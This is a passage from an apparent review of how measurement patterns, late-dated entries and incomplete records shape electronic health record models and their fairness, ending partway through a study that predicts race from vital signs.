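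These additions improved predictions of death in MIMIC-III. A similar network that replaced missing values with the mean had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the indicators and time gaps as plain inputs raised it to 0.838, and GRU-D reached 0.853. Che and colleagues also removed values from recordings of hand gestures and varied how strongly the missing rate was related to the correct answer. GRU-D did better when the relation was stronger, and it still performed well when there was none. This shows that GRU-D can learn whether a pattern is worth using in a given dataset, but not what happens if the relation changes after training.

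Newer models have overtaken GRU-D, but its decay formula is still in use. Kumar, Cypko and Amft (2026), in *Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients*, applied the same kind of formula to the memory of another recurrent network. Using data from 3,932 patients in MIMIC-IV, they trained the networks to distinguish the stages of kidney disease. A simple classifier then identified the stage from the embedding with an accuracy of 0.74 when the network accounted for time gaps and 0.63 when it did not. Kumar and colleagues also found that patients at the same stage formed tighter clusters, and describe the embeddings as clinically meaningful.

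The evidence that the time-aware network produces tighter clusters is weak. Across five splits of the data, it averaged 9.9 on a clustering score for which lower is better, against 15.9 for the plain network, but a single split accounts for the difference. Without that split, the averages are 7.9 and 7.0, which slightly favours the plain network. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because it appears in all five splits, but it may still partly reflect workflow. Patients with advanced kidney disease, many of them on dialysis, probably have blood tests on a different schedule from patients at an early stage, so the gaps between tests could themselves indicate the stage. For predicting death in intensive care, the time-aware embeddings were hardly better than the plain ones (0.90 against 0.89).

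### Filling in the gaps first

Filling in, or imputing, every missing value beforehand generally fails to hide the pattern of measurement, at least from a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data, even if the model is given no indicators of which values were missing. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues proved this in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021).

On a plot of sodium against potassium, patients who had both tests are scattered over the plane. If an analyst replaces each missing potassium value with the mean of 4.0, all patients without a potassium test fall on one straight line. If the analyst instead estimates potassium from sodium, they fall on a different line or curve. Patients with two real measurements almost never land exactly on either one, so a flexible model can treat the points there as patients without a potassium test, even without any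 record of which values were missing.

With more tests, each combination of missing values has its own surface in a space of many dimensions. Le Morvan and colleagues show that, for almost all smooth imputation formulas, surfaces of the same dimension cross only in negligibly small regions, so the original pattern can nearly always be worked out from the completed data. A flexible enough model can therefore make the best possible predictions from imputed data, whatever the reason for the missing values, and those predictions use the pattern when it is informative.

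The theorem has limits in practice. Laboratories round their results, so an imputed potassium of exactly 4.0 can look the same as a real 4.0, whereas an imputed 4.14 stands out. The theorem also covers only imputation by a fixed formula, and drawing each missing value at random from a realistic range would hide the pattern better. A real network trained on limited data may never learn to recognise such thin surfaces.

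The theorem nonetheless casts doubt on how well imputation hid which tests doctors ordered in the cancer model of Lübberstedt and colleagues. Only 43.1% of the entries in their data were real measurements. The imputed values depend on the measured ones, so they may still carry this information. It is unknown whether the predictor uses it. When the team retrained the model without imputation, the median AUROC on the Munich data changed by only 0.001. Either the visible gaps added little information, or the model could already infer the useful information from the imputed values.

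### Predicting the next event

Developers train EHR foundation models to predict one part of the record from another. In next-event prediction, the model predicts the next entry in a patient's record from the earlier ones. Hegselmann and colleagues describe CLMBR as a model of this kind, trained on 2.57 million patient records.

An entry has a time, a code for what kind of entry it is, and often a value. By the rules of probability, the score for predicting all three splits into three terms:

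log p(time, code, value | history) = log p(time | history) + log p(code | time, history) + log p(value | code, time, history).

The first term concerns when somebody will next add to the record, and the second concerns what they will add. For a laboratory test, both depend on staff decisions, and only the third term concerns the result. A model that omits values has only the first two terms, or only the second.

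Suppose a model first gives a probability of 0.3 that patient A's next entry will be a potassium test. After seeing many patients from the same ward, it learns the four-hour protocol and raises the probability to 0.9. If the test does come next, the usual penalty, −ln p, falls from 1.20 to 0.11. This improvement comes entirely from learning the ward's routine. To make such predictions, the model has to keep some trace of the ward in its internal state, which is where the embedding comes from.

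A model can still learn about illness from this objective. Staff react to the patient, so a model that predicts a move to intensive care has to pick up signs of deterioration. But the objective does not distinguish between entries prompted by the patient's condition and those prompted by a timetable. If the timetable is easier to predict, training will favour learning it.

### Data sources in Delphi-2M

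*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a prominent next-event model trained on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The model's input is a list of diagnoses, each with the patient's age when it first appeared, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It uses no laboratory values. The model predicts which of more than 1,000 diagnoses, or death, will come next and how soon.

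The diagnoses came from participants' own reports, general practitioners, hospitals, and cancer and death registries. UK Biobank did not have every source for every participant and period. When a source was missing, so were all the diagnoses that usually come from it. Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record. About 93% of septicaemia diagnoses came from hospitals, and the model predicted a septicaemia rate eight times as high in people with any other hospital data as in people without it.

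Part of this difference must be real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker on average than people who have not. But missing sources can produce a difference even among equally healthy people. Imagine 1,000 people, each with a 2% risk of septicaemia. UK Biobank has hospital records for 500 of them, and 250 of those 500 already have a hospital diagnosis. Of these 250, 2% will have a recorded case of septicaemia. The other 750 include the 500 people without hospital records, whose septicaemia would never appear in the data, so only 5 of the 750 (0.67%) will have a recorded case. A model that predicts the data accurately will give the first group three times the risk of the second.

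Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of the associations may reflect real paths to a diagnosis, but conclude that others are artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data. They also report that data sources explain some of the groupings in a map of the model's embeddings, which represent diseases rather than patients. Two diseases can therefore lie close together partly because the same kind of institution records them.

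The source effects do not account for most of what Delphi-2M learned. Without retraining, its average AUROC was 0.67 on Danish registry data, compared with 0.69 in a later period of UK Biobank. This is reassuring about how the model ranks people, but not about the rates it predicts, since AUROC depends only on ranking.

The model's accuracy also depends on how far ahead it predicts. Its average AUROC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 when at least ten years separated prediction and diagnosis. Shmatko and colleagues note that the next diagnosis often follows from an acute illness, or from doctors refining an earlier diagnosis over weeks or months. Doctors refine a diagnosis through a series of clinical steps, so part of the higher short-term accuracy may come from predicting how they complete it.

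### Reconstructing hidden values

The main alternative is masked reconstruction, in which developers hide some recorded values and the model estimates them from the rest. If the training loss measures only the error in those estimates, predicting whether or when a test will take place does not directly reduce it.

Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*, use this objective in a model called AID-MAE. They arrange each day of intensive care as a fixed grid. It holds 50 laboratory tests, hourly vital signs and the doses of five drugs that raise blood pressure. Training then has four steps:

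1. The model discards every cell that has no recorded value.
2. It hides a random quarter of the recorded values.
3. An encoder turns the remaining values into an embedding, and a decoder uses this to reconstruct the grid.
4. The penalty is the average squared error on the visible values plus the average squared error on the hidden ones. Cells that were empty from the start do not count.

Each recorded value enters the encoder with its time and its position in the grid, and the position identifies the test. The input therefore shows which tests were recorded and when, even though the model receives no missingness indicators or imputed values. In the researchers' data, sodium was missing on about 7% of patient-days and arterial oxygen saturation on more than 88%. A day with an arterial saturation value gives the encoder a different input from a day without one, whatever the result was.

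The objective also indirectly favors using the pattern of measurement, because the pattern can help the model predict masked values. If doctors order a lactate test mainly when they fear a high result, the presence of other tests ordered out of the same concern helps the model estimate a masked lactate value. Masked reconstruction therefore weakens the incentive to learn workflow but does not remove it.

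Earlier models of this type shortened every record in a training batch to the length of the shortest. Xiang and colleagues decided against this because it would discard the most data from the sickest patients. A patient with sepsis and hourly blood gas tests would end up with as few values as a stable patient with one morning blood draw. Their choice preserves useful measurements, along with the difference in how often staff took them.

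To see what the embeddings contain, Xiang and colleagues took those for the first day of stays in two kinds of intensive care unit, one for general medical patients and one for patients with heart, chest and blood vessel conditions. An algorithm sorted the embeddings into two clusters without using information about the unit. In one cluster, 97% of the admissions came from the heart and chest unit, and in the other, 80% came from the medical unit. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the embeddings capture clinically meaningful structure, reflecting both the physiology and the care context of each unit.

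The care context alone might produce the same clusters. Many patients in a heart and chest unit have just had surgery, and staff usually monitor them on a fixed schedule, with frequent arterial blood samples and drugs to support blood pressure. The grid records which tests staff ran, at what hours, and which of the five drugs they gave. An embedding that captured only these facts could probably tell the units apart without any information about how ill the patients were. A better test would sort the same patients using only which cells of the grid were filled. If that worked nearly as well, the clusters would be weak evidence about physiology. One could run a similar comparison for race, sex or age.

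AID-MAE predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.864 for DuETT, an older model that marks missing cells explicitly. Leaving out the markers did not hurt accuracy. This would be expected if the pattern of recorded cells already carried the same information, although AID-MAE also differs from DuETT in other ways. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles informative missingness only implicitly, and suggest that training encourages embeddings that do not depend on which values are missing. Hiding values at random may make a model robust to random gaps, but this robustness may not extend to the gaps doctors leave, which are not random.

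### Entries that arrive late

A related artefact arises because information can enter the record after the event it describes. A blood sample taken at noon may have a result at 3 p.m., and the diagnosis that explains a stay may get its final code after the patient has gone home. If such an entry is dated to the start of the stay, the embedding of the first day will contain information from later days.

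The diagnosis codes that predicted death so well in the previous section are an extreme case. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that MIMIC keeps only the final set of codes, with no log of changes, so a researcher cannot reconstruct which diagnoses the doctors knew on the first day. It is safe to assume they knew some of them, such as diabetes carried over from an earlier visit. Other codes, such as the one for an order not to resuscitate, record decisions about care as much as disease. That code ranked first or second in importance in two of the three models.

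A code for a superficial injury to the cornea also ranked among the 20 most important in one model, which is odd for a minor eye problem. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code signals a low risk of death. This is a guess, since the importance score does not show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk. If they are right, the model was using the fact that doctors had recorded a minor problem as a sign of health.

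In *EHR2Trace*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such timing errors affect a model. For each entry, their software stores both the time of the event and the time the information became available. In one sample record, staff drew blood for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission and the result became available at 48 hours, so a model making a prediction at 44 hours should not receive the result.

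The experiment covered 131,007 patients in MIMIC-IV whose stay lasted at least 72 hours. The outcome was death by the day after discharge. The researchers prepared the records in two main ways. "Filtered" records contained only entries available at the time of prediction, while "backdated" records placed all diagnoses from the stay at the moment of admission.

| Training records | Test records | AUROC 6 hours after admission | AUROC 48 hours after admission |
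|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Filtered | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 | 0.963 |
| Backdated | Filtered | 0.642 | 0.694 |

The second row shows what a researcher would see after making the mistake in both training and testing. The third row is closer to what would happen in a hospital, where the later diagnoses don't exist yet. In that setting, the model trained on backdated records does much worse than one that never had them, because it learned to rely on the missing codes and neglected weaker signs that are still available. Delays in laboratory results mattered far less. A third model, which used each entry's event time and ignored when the entry became available, came within 0.012 of the model trained on filtered records when both made predictions from filtered records.

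Yang and colleagues used logistic regression on code counts, not an embedding model, so the size of the effect may differ for embeddings. The mechanism should also apply to a foundation model trained on backdated sequences, because late diagnoses appear in those sequences before the events that led to them. Anyone who reuses the model's embeddings may not know how the original team dated the entries.

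Text records can have the same fault. Hegselmann and colleagues reported that their best language model had an average AUROC of 0.774 across four groups of tasks, slightly above CLMBR's 0.769. They have since warned that their text included the length of the current stay, when one of the tasks was to predict whether a patient would stay for at least seven days. They say that correcting this will probably change the results.

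## Are some groups of patients measured less often than others?

An embedding that encodes how often staff measured a patient can treat groups unequally if equally ill patients are measured at different rates. Most research on whether they are comes from US hospitals and compares Black, Hispanic and White patients. Within a single visit, the differences in measurement are mostly small once researchers account for illness, and some favour the group expected to be at a disadvantage. It is harder to measure how often patients see a doctor and how much of their care ends up in one record.

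### Matched visits to two emergency departments

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared 878,134 emergency visits by Black and White adults at two teaching hospitals, the University of Michigan's in Ann Arbor and the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC-IV. In Boston, White patients had a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits and Black patients in 60.5%. This raw 9.1-point gap is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because the White patients were older (a median of 55 years against 46) and nurses gave them more urgent triage scores on arrival, on average.

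The team therefore paired Black patients' visits with visits to the same hospital by White patients of the same age, sex, triage score and complaint. Dropping visits without a match left 47,160 pairs in Boston and 70,755 in Ann Arbor, which included 51% and 69% of the Black patients' visits. The team then compared how often the two groups received seven common tests.

| Test | White rate minus Black rate, Boston | White rate minus Black rate, Ann Arbor |
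|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

For the other three tests (arterial blood gas, d-dimer and BNP, a marker of heart failure), no difference was statistically significant at both hospitals.

The university's press release, *Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024), gives a larger figure, with testing rates up to 4.5% higher for White patients. This does not match the paper's main results, either as percentage points or as a relative difference. The largest gap in favour of White patients is 2.0 percentage points. In relative terms, White patients in Boston had about 3% more blood counts and 8% more blood cultures. The 4.5% may come from a secondary analysis, but a gap of up to 2 points, or 20 tests per 1,000 visits, is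 a better summary.

Admission to hospital explains some of this gap, because patients who stay get more tests. Even after matching, the Boston hospital admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients. Some of the differences narrowed when Chang and colleagues compared admitted patients only with each other, and did the same for discharged patients. They call admission a partial explanation and do not estimate how much of the gap it explains. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret, because an abnormal blood test can lead to admission, and the decision to admit may reflect the same unequal judgement as the decision to test.

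The triage score may also be biased. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) lists Black or Hispanic race, Medicaid insurance and a preference for Spanish among the established risk factors for lower priority in emergency departments. If nurses give Black patients less urgent scores for the same illness, matching on the score pairs Black patients with White patients who are less ill, and the true gap in testing is larger than it looks. Chang and colleagues got similar results when they matched without the score, which makes triage bias a less likely source of error. But without the score, the main control for severity is the patient's complaint, and a complaint such as chest pain can come from anything from a pulled muscle to a heart attack.

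Troponin, a marker of heart damage, is the clear exception to the pattern, because Black patients were tested for it more often. The team did not match patients on chronic disease, so the extra tests may reflect higher rates of high blood pressure or heart disease among Black patients of the same age. Unmeasured differences in illness could also make the gaps in the other tests look larger or smaller than they are.

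### Undertesting or overtesting

A lower rate of testing does not by itself mean that a group gets too few tests. Suppose doctors see 100 White and 100 Black patients with the same complaint, and ten in each group have a condition that a scan would reveal.

| | Scanned | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Black patients, if White patients are overtested | 30 | 10 | 0 |
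| Black patients, if they are undertested | 30 | 7 | 3 |

The scanning rates are 40% and 30% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know what the scans found and which patients later turned out to be ill.

Either case can mislead a model that is given the order for a scan but not the result. If White patients are overtested, 25% of scanned White patients are ill, compared with 33% of scanned Black patients, so the same order indicates different risks. If Black patients are undertested, no unscanned White patients are ill, but 3 of the 70 unscanned Black patients are, so the lack of a scan also indicates different risks.

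Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, looked for negative tests in 3.68 million emergency visits and hospital stays in four US states. These visits and stays ended with a diagnosis of nausea or vomiting, abdominal pain, chest pain or fainting. Coding rules allow a symptom as the main diagnosis only if doctors found no more specific one, so a scan, endoscopy or stress test in these patients was presumably negative.

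Among patients sent home from the emergency department, the odds of having such a test were 0.74 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjusting for hospital, insurance and neighbourhood income. If 34% of White patients had the test, about 28% of comparable Black patients would have it. The odds ratio between Black and White patients was 0.92 for those kept under observation and 1.00 for those admitted. Hispanic patients sent home had the same odds as White patients.

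Ellenbogen and colleagues conclude that White patients may get more unnecessary tests, but they also worry that doctors miss more diagnoses in Black patients. Their main sample cannot settle this because it selects patients by final diagnosis, so it excludes a patient who came in with abdominal pain and whose scan revealed appendicitis. Selecting patients by their reason for coming avoids this problem, and it gave a testing gap of similar size. The gap is therefore not a product of how patients were selected, but it is still unclear which patients had the right amount of testing.

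*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) reports no significant racial differences in how often emergency doctors ordered laboratory tests for children. But among the children who had tests, doctors were less likely to admit Black and Hispanic children than White children. Doctors may have tested Black and Hispanic children when they were less ill, or they may have needed worse results before admitting them. Girls were more likely than boys to have laboratory tests and less likely to be admitted afterwards, and the same two explanations could apply.

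### Vital signs, glucose and lactate in intensive care

Intensive care staff measure everyone often, so patient groups there differ more in how often they are measured than in whether they are measured at all. A team from Berkeley and San Francisco developed a general method for detecting these differences. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III, all of whom had an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery for monitoring blood pressure and drawing blood.

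Let Y be the number of measurements of some quantity in the first 24 hours, A the patient's group, and W the patient's severity scores and other characteristics. The method estimates

θ(a) = E[ E(Y | A = a, W) ].

The inner term is the expected number of measurements for a patient in group a with characteristics W. The outer term averages this over the characteristics of the whole cohort, so every group has the same mix of severity and age. Shi and colleagues fitted one model for the number of measurements and another for the chance of belonging to each group. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is right.

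After this adjustment, White patients had an average of 34.2 blood pressure readings on the first day, compared with 32.8 for Black patients and 32.4 for Hispanic patients. The gap was wider for temperature, which was measured 11.7 times for White patients and 9.7 times for Black patients. There was no consistent racial pattern in laboratory tests, although White patients had slightly more hematocrit tests (2.75, against 2.49 for Black patients), which measure the share of red cells in the blood. Patients over 65 had more temperature readings than those aged 18 to 30 (12.2 against 9.7) but fewer laboratory tests.

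Shi and colleagues found no consistent differences by insurance or language, but their data were unlikely to show any because only 261 patients had no insurance and the language field was empty for 41% of patients.

These counts describe what entered the record, which can differ from how closely staff watched the patient. Bedside monitors track heart rate and oxygen continuously, but the record keeps only the values that nurses verify. A patient with fewer recorded values may have had the same monitoring and less frequent charting. A model trained on the record would learn the difference whether it came from monitoring or charting. The measurement pattern alone predicted death within the next 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76.

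The severity scores are another weakness of this study, as they are of most other intensive care studies. They are calculated from measurements, and analysts commonly score a missing measurement as normal. A group with fewer tests can therefore appear healthier than it is, and adjusting for the score then hides part of the undertesting.

Two studies of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV each looked at one type of blood test and found more testing in some minority groups. *Variation in monitoring* (Teotia, Jia and colleagues, 2023) examined glucose testing in 24,927 patients. Black, Hispanic and White patients were about equally likely to have a glucose test on the first day. Over the whole stay, Black patients had 6% more glucose readings per day than White patients and Hispanic patients had 11% more, after adjustment for severity, other illnesses and treatment.

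*Moving beyond the empty cell* suggests that clinicians may have thought these patients were at greater risk of low blood sugar. Their risk may in fact have been greater. Diabetes was more common among Black (18.6%) and Hispanic patients (17.9%) than among White patients (11.4%), and adjusting for a diagnosis does not account for how unstable a patient's glucose is.

Limited English had the opposite effect, as patients who were proficient in English had 8% more glucose readings than those who were not. Effects multiply in this type of model, so a Hispanic patient with limited English would have only about 3% more readings than a White patient proficient in English (1.11 ÷ 1.08). Most of the Hispanic patients had limited English, so an analysis of ethnicity alone would miss much of what affected how often they were measured.

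Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied lactate testing in 15,601 patients. The odds of a test on the first day were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Later testing did not differ significantly by race, but women had 6% fewer tests than men.

The type of admission had a much larger effect. Patients with a planned admission had 70% more lactate tests than other patients, probably because many had just had major surgery and were on a fixed monitoring schedule. In this cohort, 20% of White patients had a planned admission, compared with 11% of all other patients. That difference alone would give White patients about 6% more lactate tests, which is as large as several of the gaps researchers report by race or sex.

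The gaps can be much larger in who gets a first test. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, White patients had an arterial blood gas test in 5.6% of hospital encounters, Asian patients in 3.4%, Black patients in 2.8% and Hispanic patients in 1.9%. Among patients who had a first test, the number of repeat tests was similar across groups. The paper describes the groups' severity scores as similar, but two of the hospital systems, Emory and Grady, supplied no scores. The rates also combine data from several hospitals, so the gaps may partly reflect where patients went for care.

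### Care that never reaches the record

All these studies begin when a patient arrives. A patient's record can also contain little data because the patient made few visits or was seen in another health system. Detecting these two causes requires different data.

*Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) presents a statistical model that infers the severity of heart failure from patients' records. The model lets groups differ in how severe the disease is when care begins, how fast it progresses and how often patients come in. Black patients saw clinicians for heart failure 10% less often than White patients with equally severe disease, and Black and Asian patients tended to start care at a more severe stage. A model that wrongly assumes equal visit rates would infer milder disease from the missing visits. The paper proves that ignoring any of the three differences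 biases the severity estimates.

To find out how many visits a record misses, researchers need a second source, usually insurance claims. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, linked the two in Florida and gave each patient a continuity score:

continuity = ½ × (outpatient visits in the EHR ÷ outpatient visits in claims + hospital stays in the EHR ÷ hospital stays in claims).

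They called scores of at least 20% high. Then they trained models to predict a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, with these AUROCs under their broadest definition of the disease:

| Training records | Tested on high continuity | Tested on low continuity |
|---|---|---|
| High continuity | 0.901 | 0.569 |
| Low continuity | 0.600 | 0.795 |
| All | 0.860 | 0.788 |

A model trained only on fairly complete records was barely better than guessing on fragmented ones. One likely reason is that a patient with no diagnosis of high blood pressure in a complete record usually does not have it, while a patient with a fragmented record may be treated for it at another clinic. Differences in insurance do not explain the drop in performance, which was just as steep among Medicaid patients alone (from 0.906 to 0.587).

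Among patients with diabetes in Huang and colleagues' data, 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Black patients had high continuity, compared with 20% of White patients, and White patients made up 64% of the low-continuity group. These figures do not support the paper's warning that patients with incomplete records are predominantly from racial and ethnic minorities. Part of the difference arises because Medicaid patients had much higher continuity than Medicare patients, but within each programme, Black and Hispanic patients still had higher continuity than White patients.

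The results on fairness are mixed too, because the direction of the gap between groups depended on how the team defined diabetes. With the broadest definition, the model trained on all records wrongly predicted diabetes in 7% of White, 17% of Hispanic and 19% of Black patients who did not have it. When the definition required a high blood sugar test result, the figures were 6% for White, 5% for Hispanic and 1% for Black patients.

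The continuity score does not account for care that a patient never received. Someone who sees a doctor once a year, always in the same system, can have perfect continuity and very little data. People without insurance have no claims, so they do not appear in the study. They may be the worst affected. The review *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) reports that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured White patients to have a primary care provider that uses electronic records.

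The formula also fails for patients with no hospital stays, because it divides by zero. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, fixed this by scoring these patients on outpatient visits alone. They recommend a threshold of about 30% for deciding whether a record is complete enough for research, but caution that keeping only patients above a threshold may exclude underserved groups.

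*Mining for Equitable Health* (2023), by Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues, created gaps in real patient records to imitate different levels of access to care. Getzen and Long told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that they did this because researchers usually do not know what a real record lacks. The simulation accounted for links between entries, since a patient who gets diabetes care elsewhere will lack both the diagnosis and the insulin prescription. If a simulation deleted entries independently, the insulin would often remain and a model could still infer the diabetes, so the gaps would seem less harmful than they are.

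Models that predicted high blood pressure and diabetes did worse for patients with poorer simulated access, and the loss was greater for Black patients than for White patients. This suggests how gaps in records would affect predictions if they followed the simulated pattern. The simulation does not measure how common such gaps are, so its results are compatible with the higher continuity of Black patients' records in Florida.

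### What could explain the differences

Each study design rules out some explanations and leaves others open.

| Explanation | How researchers addressed it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Different illness | Chang and colleagues matched on complaint and triage score; Shi and colleagues adjusted for severity scores | Chronic disease, unrecorded symptoms, and bias in the scores |
| Different hospitals | Chang and colleagues matched within each hospital; Ellenbogen and colleagues adjusted for the hospital | Different wards, teams and shifts within one hospital |
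| Insurance | Ellenbogen and colleagues compared Medicaid patients with one another | Whether the result also holds for laboratory tests |
| Access to care | The heart failure model estimated visit rates at equal severity | People who never seek care or cannot get it |
| Guidelines and protocols | Pradhan and colleagues adjusted for planned admission and source of infection | Which tests a protocol required and which a clinician chose |
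| Clinician bias | No direct measurement | Whether it accounts for any of the remaining gap |

Insurance and choice of hospital are unlikely to be the main causes of the gap in the scans and stress tests that Ellenbogen and colleagues studied. Among Medicaid patients sent home from the emergency department, the odds ratio for Black patients was 0.72, about the same as in the full sample. The gap grew only slightly when the team stopped adjusting for the hospital. It was much smaller among Medicare patients aged 65 and over (0.93), perhaps because doctors scan older people of any race more readily.

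Any gap in testing between groups that remains after adjustment may reflect clinician bias, but it also includes the effects of any differences in illness and routine that the data do not record. Emergency departments offer a partial solution, since patients there generally do not choose their doctor. If chance largely determines who treats whom, researchers could compare how often different doctors test similar patients of each group, and then check whether the patients of doctors who test less return with a missed diagnosis. The comparison would help separate doctors' habits from patients' illnesses, and the check would help distinguish undertesting from overtesting.

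## Can race, sex and age be read from an embedding that was never given them?

An embedding can encode race even if the model was never given it, if other entries in the record reveal it. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding. In intensive care data, probes recover sex, age and race well, but not well enough to identify them reliably in individual patients. It is much less clear which entries supply this information, and an attribute that a probe can recover does not necessarily affect any prediction.

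### How a probe works

Probing takes five steps:

1. Researchers train a model for some other purpose, such as predicting death, without giving it the attribute. They then freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. They run each patient's record through the model and save the embedding.
3. They look up the attribute, such as the patient's sex, in a separate table.
4. They train a small classifier to predict the attribute from the embedding, using some of the patients.
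5. They measure its AUROC on the other patients.

An embedding cannot contain more information about the attribute than the record it came from. If X is the record, Z the embedding and A the attribute, and I stands for information as before, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

A useful comparison for the probe is a classifier that predicts the attribute directly from the record. If this classifier does hardly better than the probe, the embedding has kept nearly all the usable information about the attribute. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more flexible classifier might still predict the attribute from the embedding.

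*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a probe on a frozen chest X-ray model with three radiologists who judged sex, age and race from the same 480 images. It reports that the model encoded these attributes beyond human levels.

### Models trained to predict death and organ failure

Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, applied probes to models trained on 38,766 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. Some models used the first 48 hours of a stay to predict death in hospital. Others predicted, hour by hour, the patient's SOFA score a day later. SOFA rates organ failure from 0 to 24. The team used three types of neural network for each task and trained a further set of SOFA models on sepsis patients only, for a total of nine models.

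The inputs were 108 series of laboratory results, vital signs and treatments, and did not include age, sex, race or chronic conditions. The probe, a two-layer network, distinguished men from women, Black from White patients, and patients under 67 from older ones.

| AUROC | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the time series, MIMIC-IV | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.833 |
| From the hidden layers of the nine models, MIMIC-IV | 0.823–0.851 | 0.845–0.869 | 0.767–0.810 |
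| The same models and probes on eICU | 0.654–0.729 | 0.722–0.786 | 0.709–0.767 |

A transformer trained to predict death gave the highest MIMIC-IV scores for all three attributes. Its score for race was within 0.023 of the score from the classifier that had the full time series, so training for a clinical target had removed little of the demographic information. A hidden layer with hundreds of numbers can pass on much of its input whether or not the task requires it, so this result does not show that training favoured such information.

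An AUROC of 0.81 still leaves a lot of doubt about any one patient's race. At that AUROC, a suitable threshold might correctly classify 73% of Black patients and 73% of White patients. But White patients had almost eight times as many stays as Black patients, so about three-quarters of the stays that the probe labelled as Black would belong to White patients. Even with this uncertainty, a model will treat groups differently if its scores shift with the probability that a patient belongs to a group.

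Liao and colleagues also added age, sex, race and 15 chronic conditions to the SOFA model's inputs. Its average error stayed at about 1.7 points, which they take as further evidence that the time series already contains this information. But the experiment cannot rule out that this information is unnecessary for predicting SOFA, whether or not the time series contains it. SOFA is calculated from quantities such as creatinine, platelets and blood pressure, so recent values may predict it well without demographics.

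### What information did the probe use?

A probe for sex can use physiological differences, since men have higher average haemoglobin and creatinine than women. The signal for race could come partly from illness. Kidney disease is more common among Black Americans than White Americans, and Liao and colleagues' probes detected kidney disease with an AUROC of about 0.9. The measurement pattern and treatment could also contribute. Of the 108 inputs, 16 record interventions such as ventilation, transfusion and antibiotics, which reflect clinicians' decisions as well as the patient's condition.

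The paper does not explain how the team handled missing values, so readers cannot judge how much the pattern contributed. It does name the software that prepared the data, METRE, which Liao and Voldman (2023) describe in detail in *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care*. METRE arranges each stay as an hourly grid. In MIMIC-IV, heart rate had a new value every 1.07 hours on average and troponin T only every 131 hours, so METRE has to fill in nearly all the troponin cells. By default, it adds a missingness indicator for every numeric variable, but users can drop these indicators.

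METRE extracts 92 laboratory tests and vital signs and 16 interventions, which add up to 108 without the indicators. The team may therefore have dropped the indicators, or kept them and left them out of the count. Even without the indicators, a flexible model can often work out from the filled-in values which cells were empty, as the theorem of Le Morvan and colleagues implies. Liao and Voldman warned when they introduced METRE that a model may associate the outcome with a pattern of recording instead of with physiology.

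The lower scores on eICU don't resolve the question either. Scores fell by 0.11 to 0.17 for sex and by 0.04 to 0.07 for race. The large drop for sex is surprising if the probe relied on differences in blood chemistry, which should be much the same in every hospital. The probe may instead have relied on local routines in Boston. But eICU lacks 15 of METRE's variables, so the models received no real data for them, and this alone could have caused much of the drop. Diabetes, unlike sex and race, was easier to recover in eICU than in MIMIC-IV for most of the models.

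The team also used the Boston probes on eICU without retraining them. A low score therefore means that those probes recovered sex less well, but the embeddings may still contain the information. When the team trained the whole system on eICU instead, the AUROCs for the various attributes ranged from 0.697 to 0.878.

These experiments therefore do not show whether the demographic information comes from how often patients were measured or from the measured values. Liao and colleagues say that explaining the result was outside the scope of their study. Their finding that embeddings contain information about race is solid, but it is not evidence that the information comes from unequal measurement.

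### Race from four vital signs

One study makes the separation, but for vital signs rather than an embedding. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation during the first 24 hours of intensive care. They compared 844 Black and 844 White patients from eICU, matched approximately on age, sex, diagnosis and severity.

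With all four vital signs, the team's best model had an AUROC of 0.74. Its inputs included the number of measurements staff took, in total and in each of the first six hours, as well as the values of the vital signs, although the paper's subtitle attributes the result to the values alone. The team then trained models on parts of the data.

| Inputs | AUROC, Black against White patients |
|---|---|
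| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
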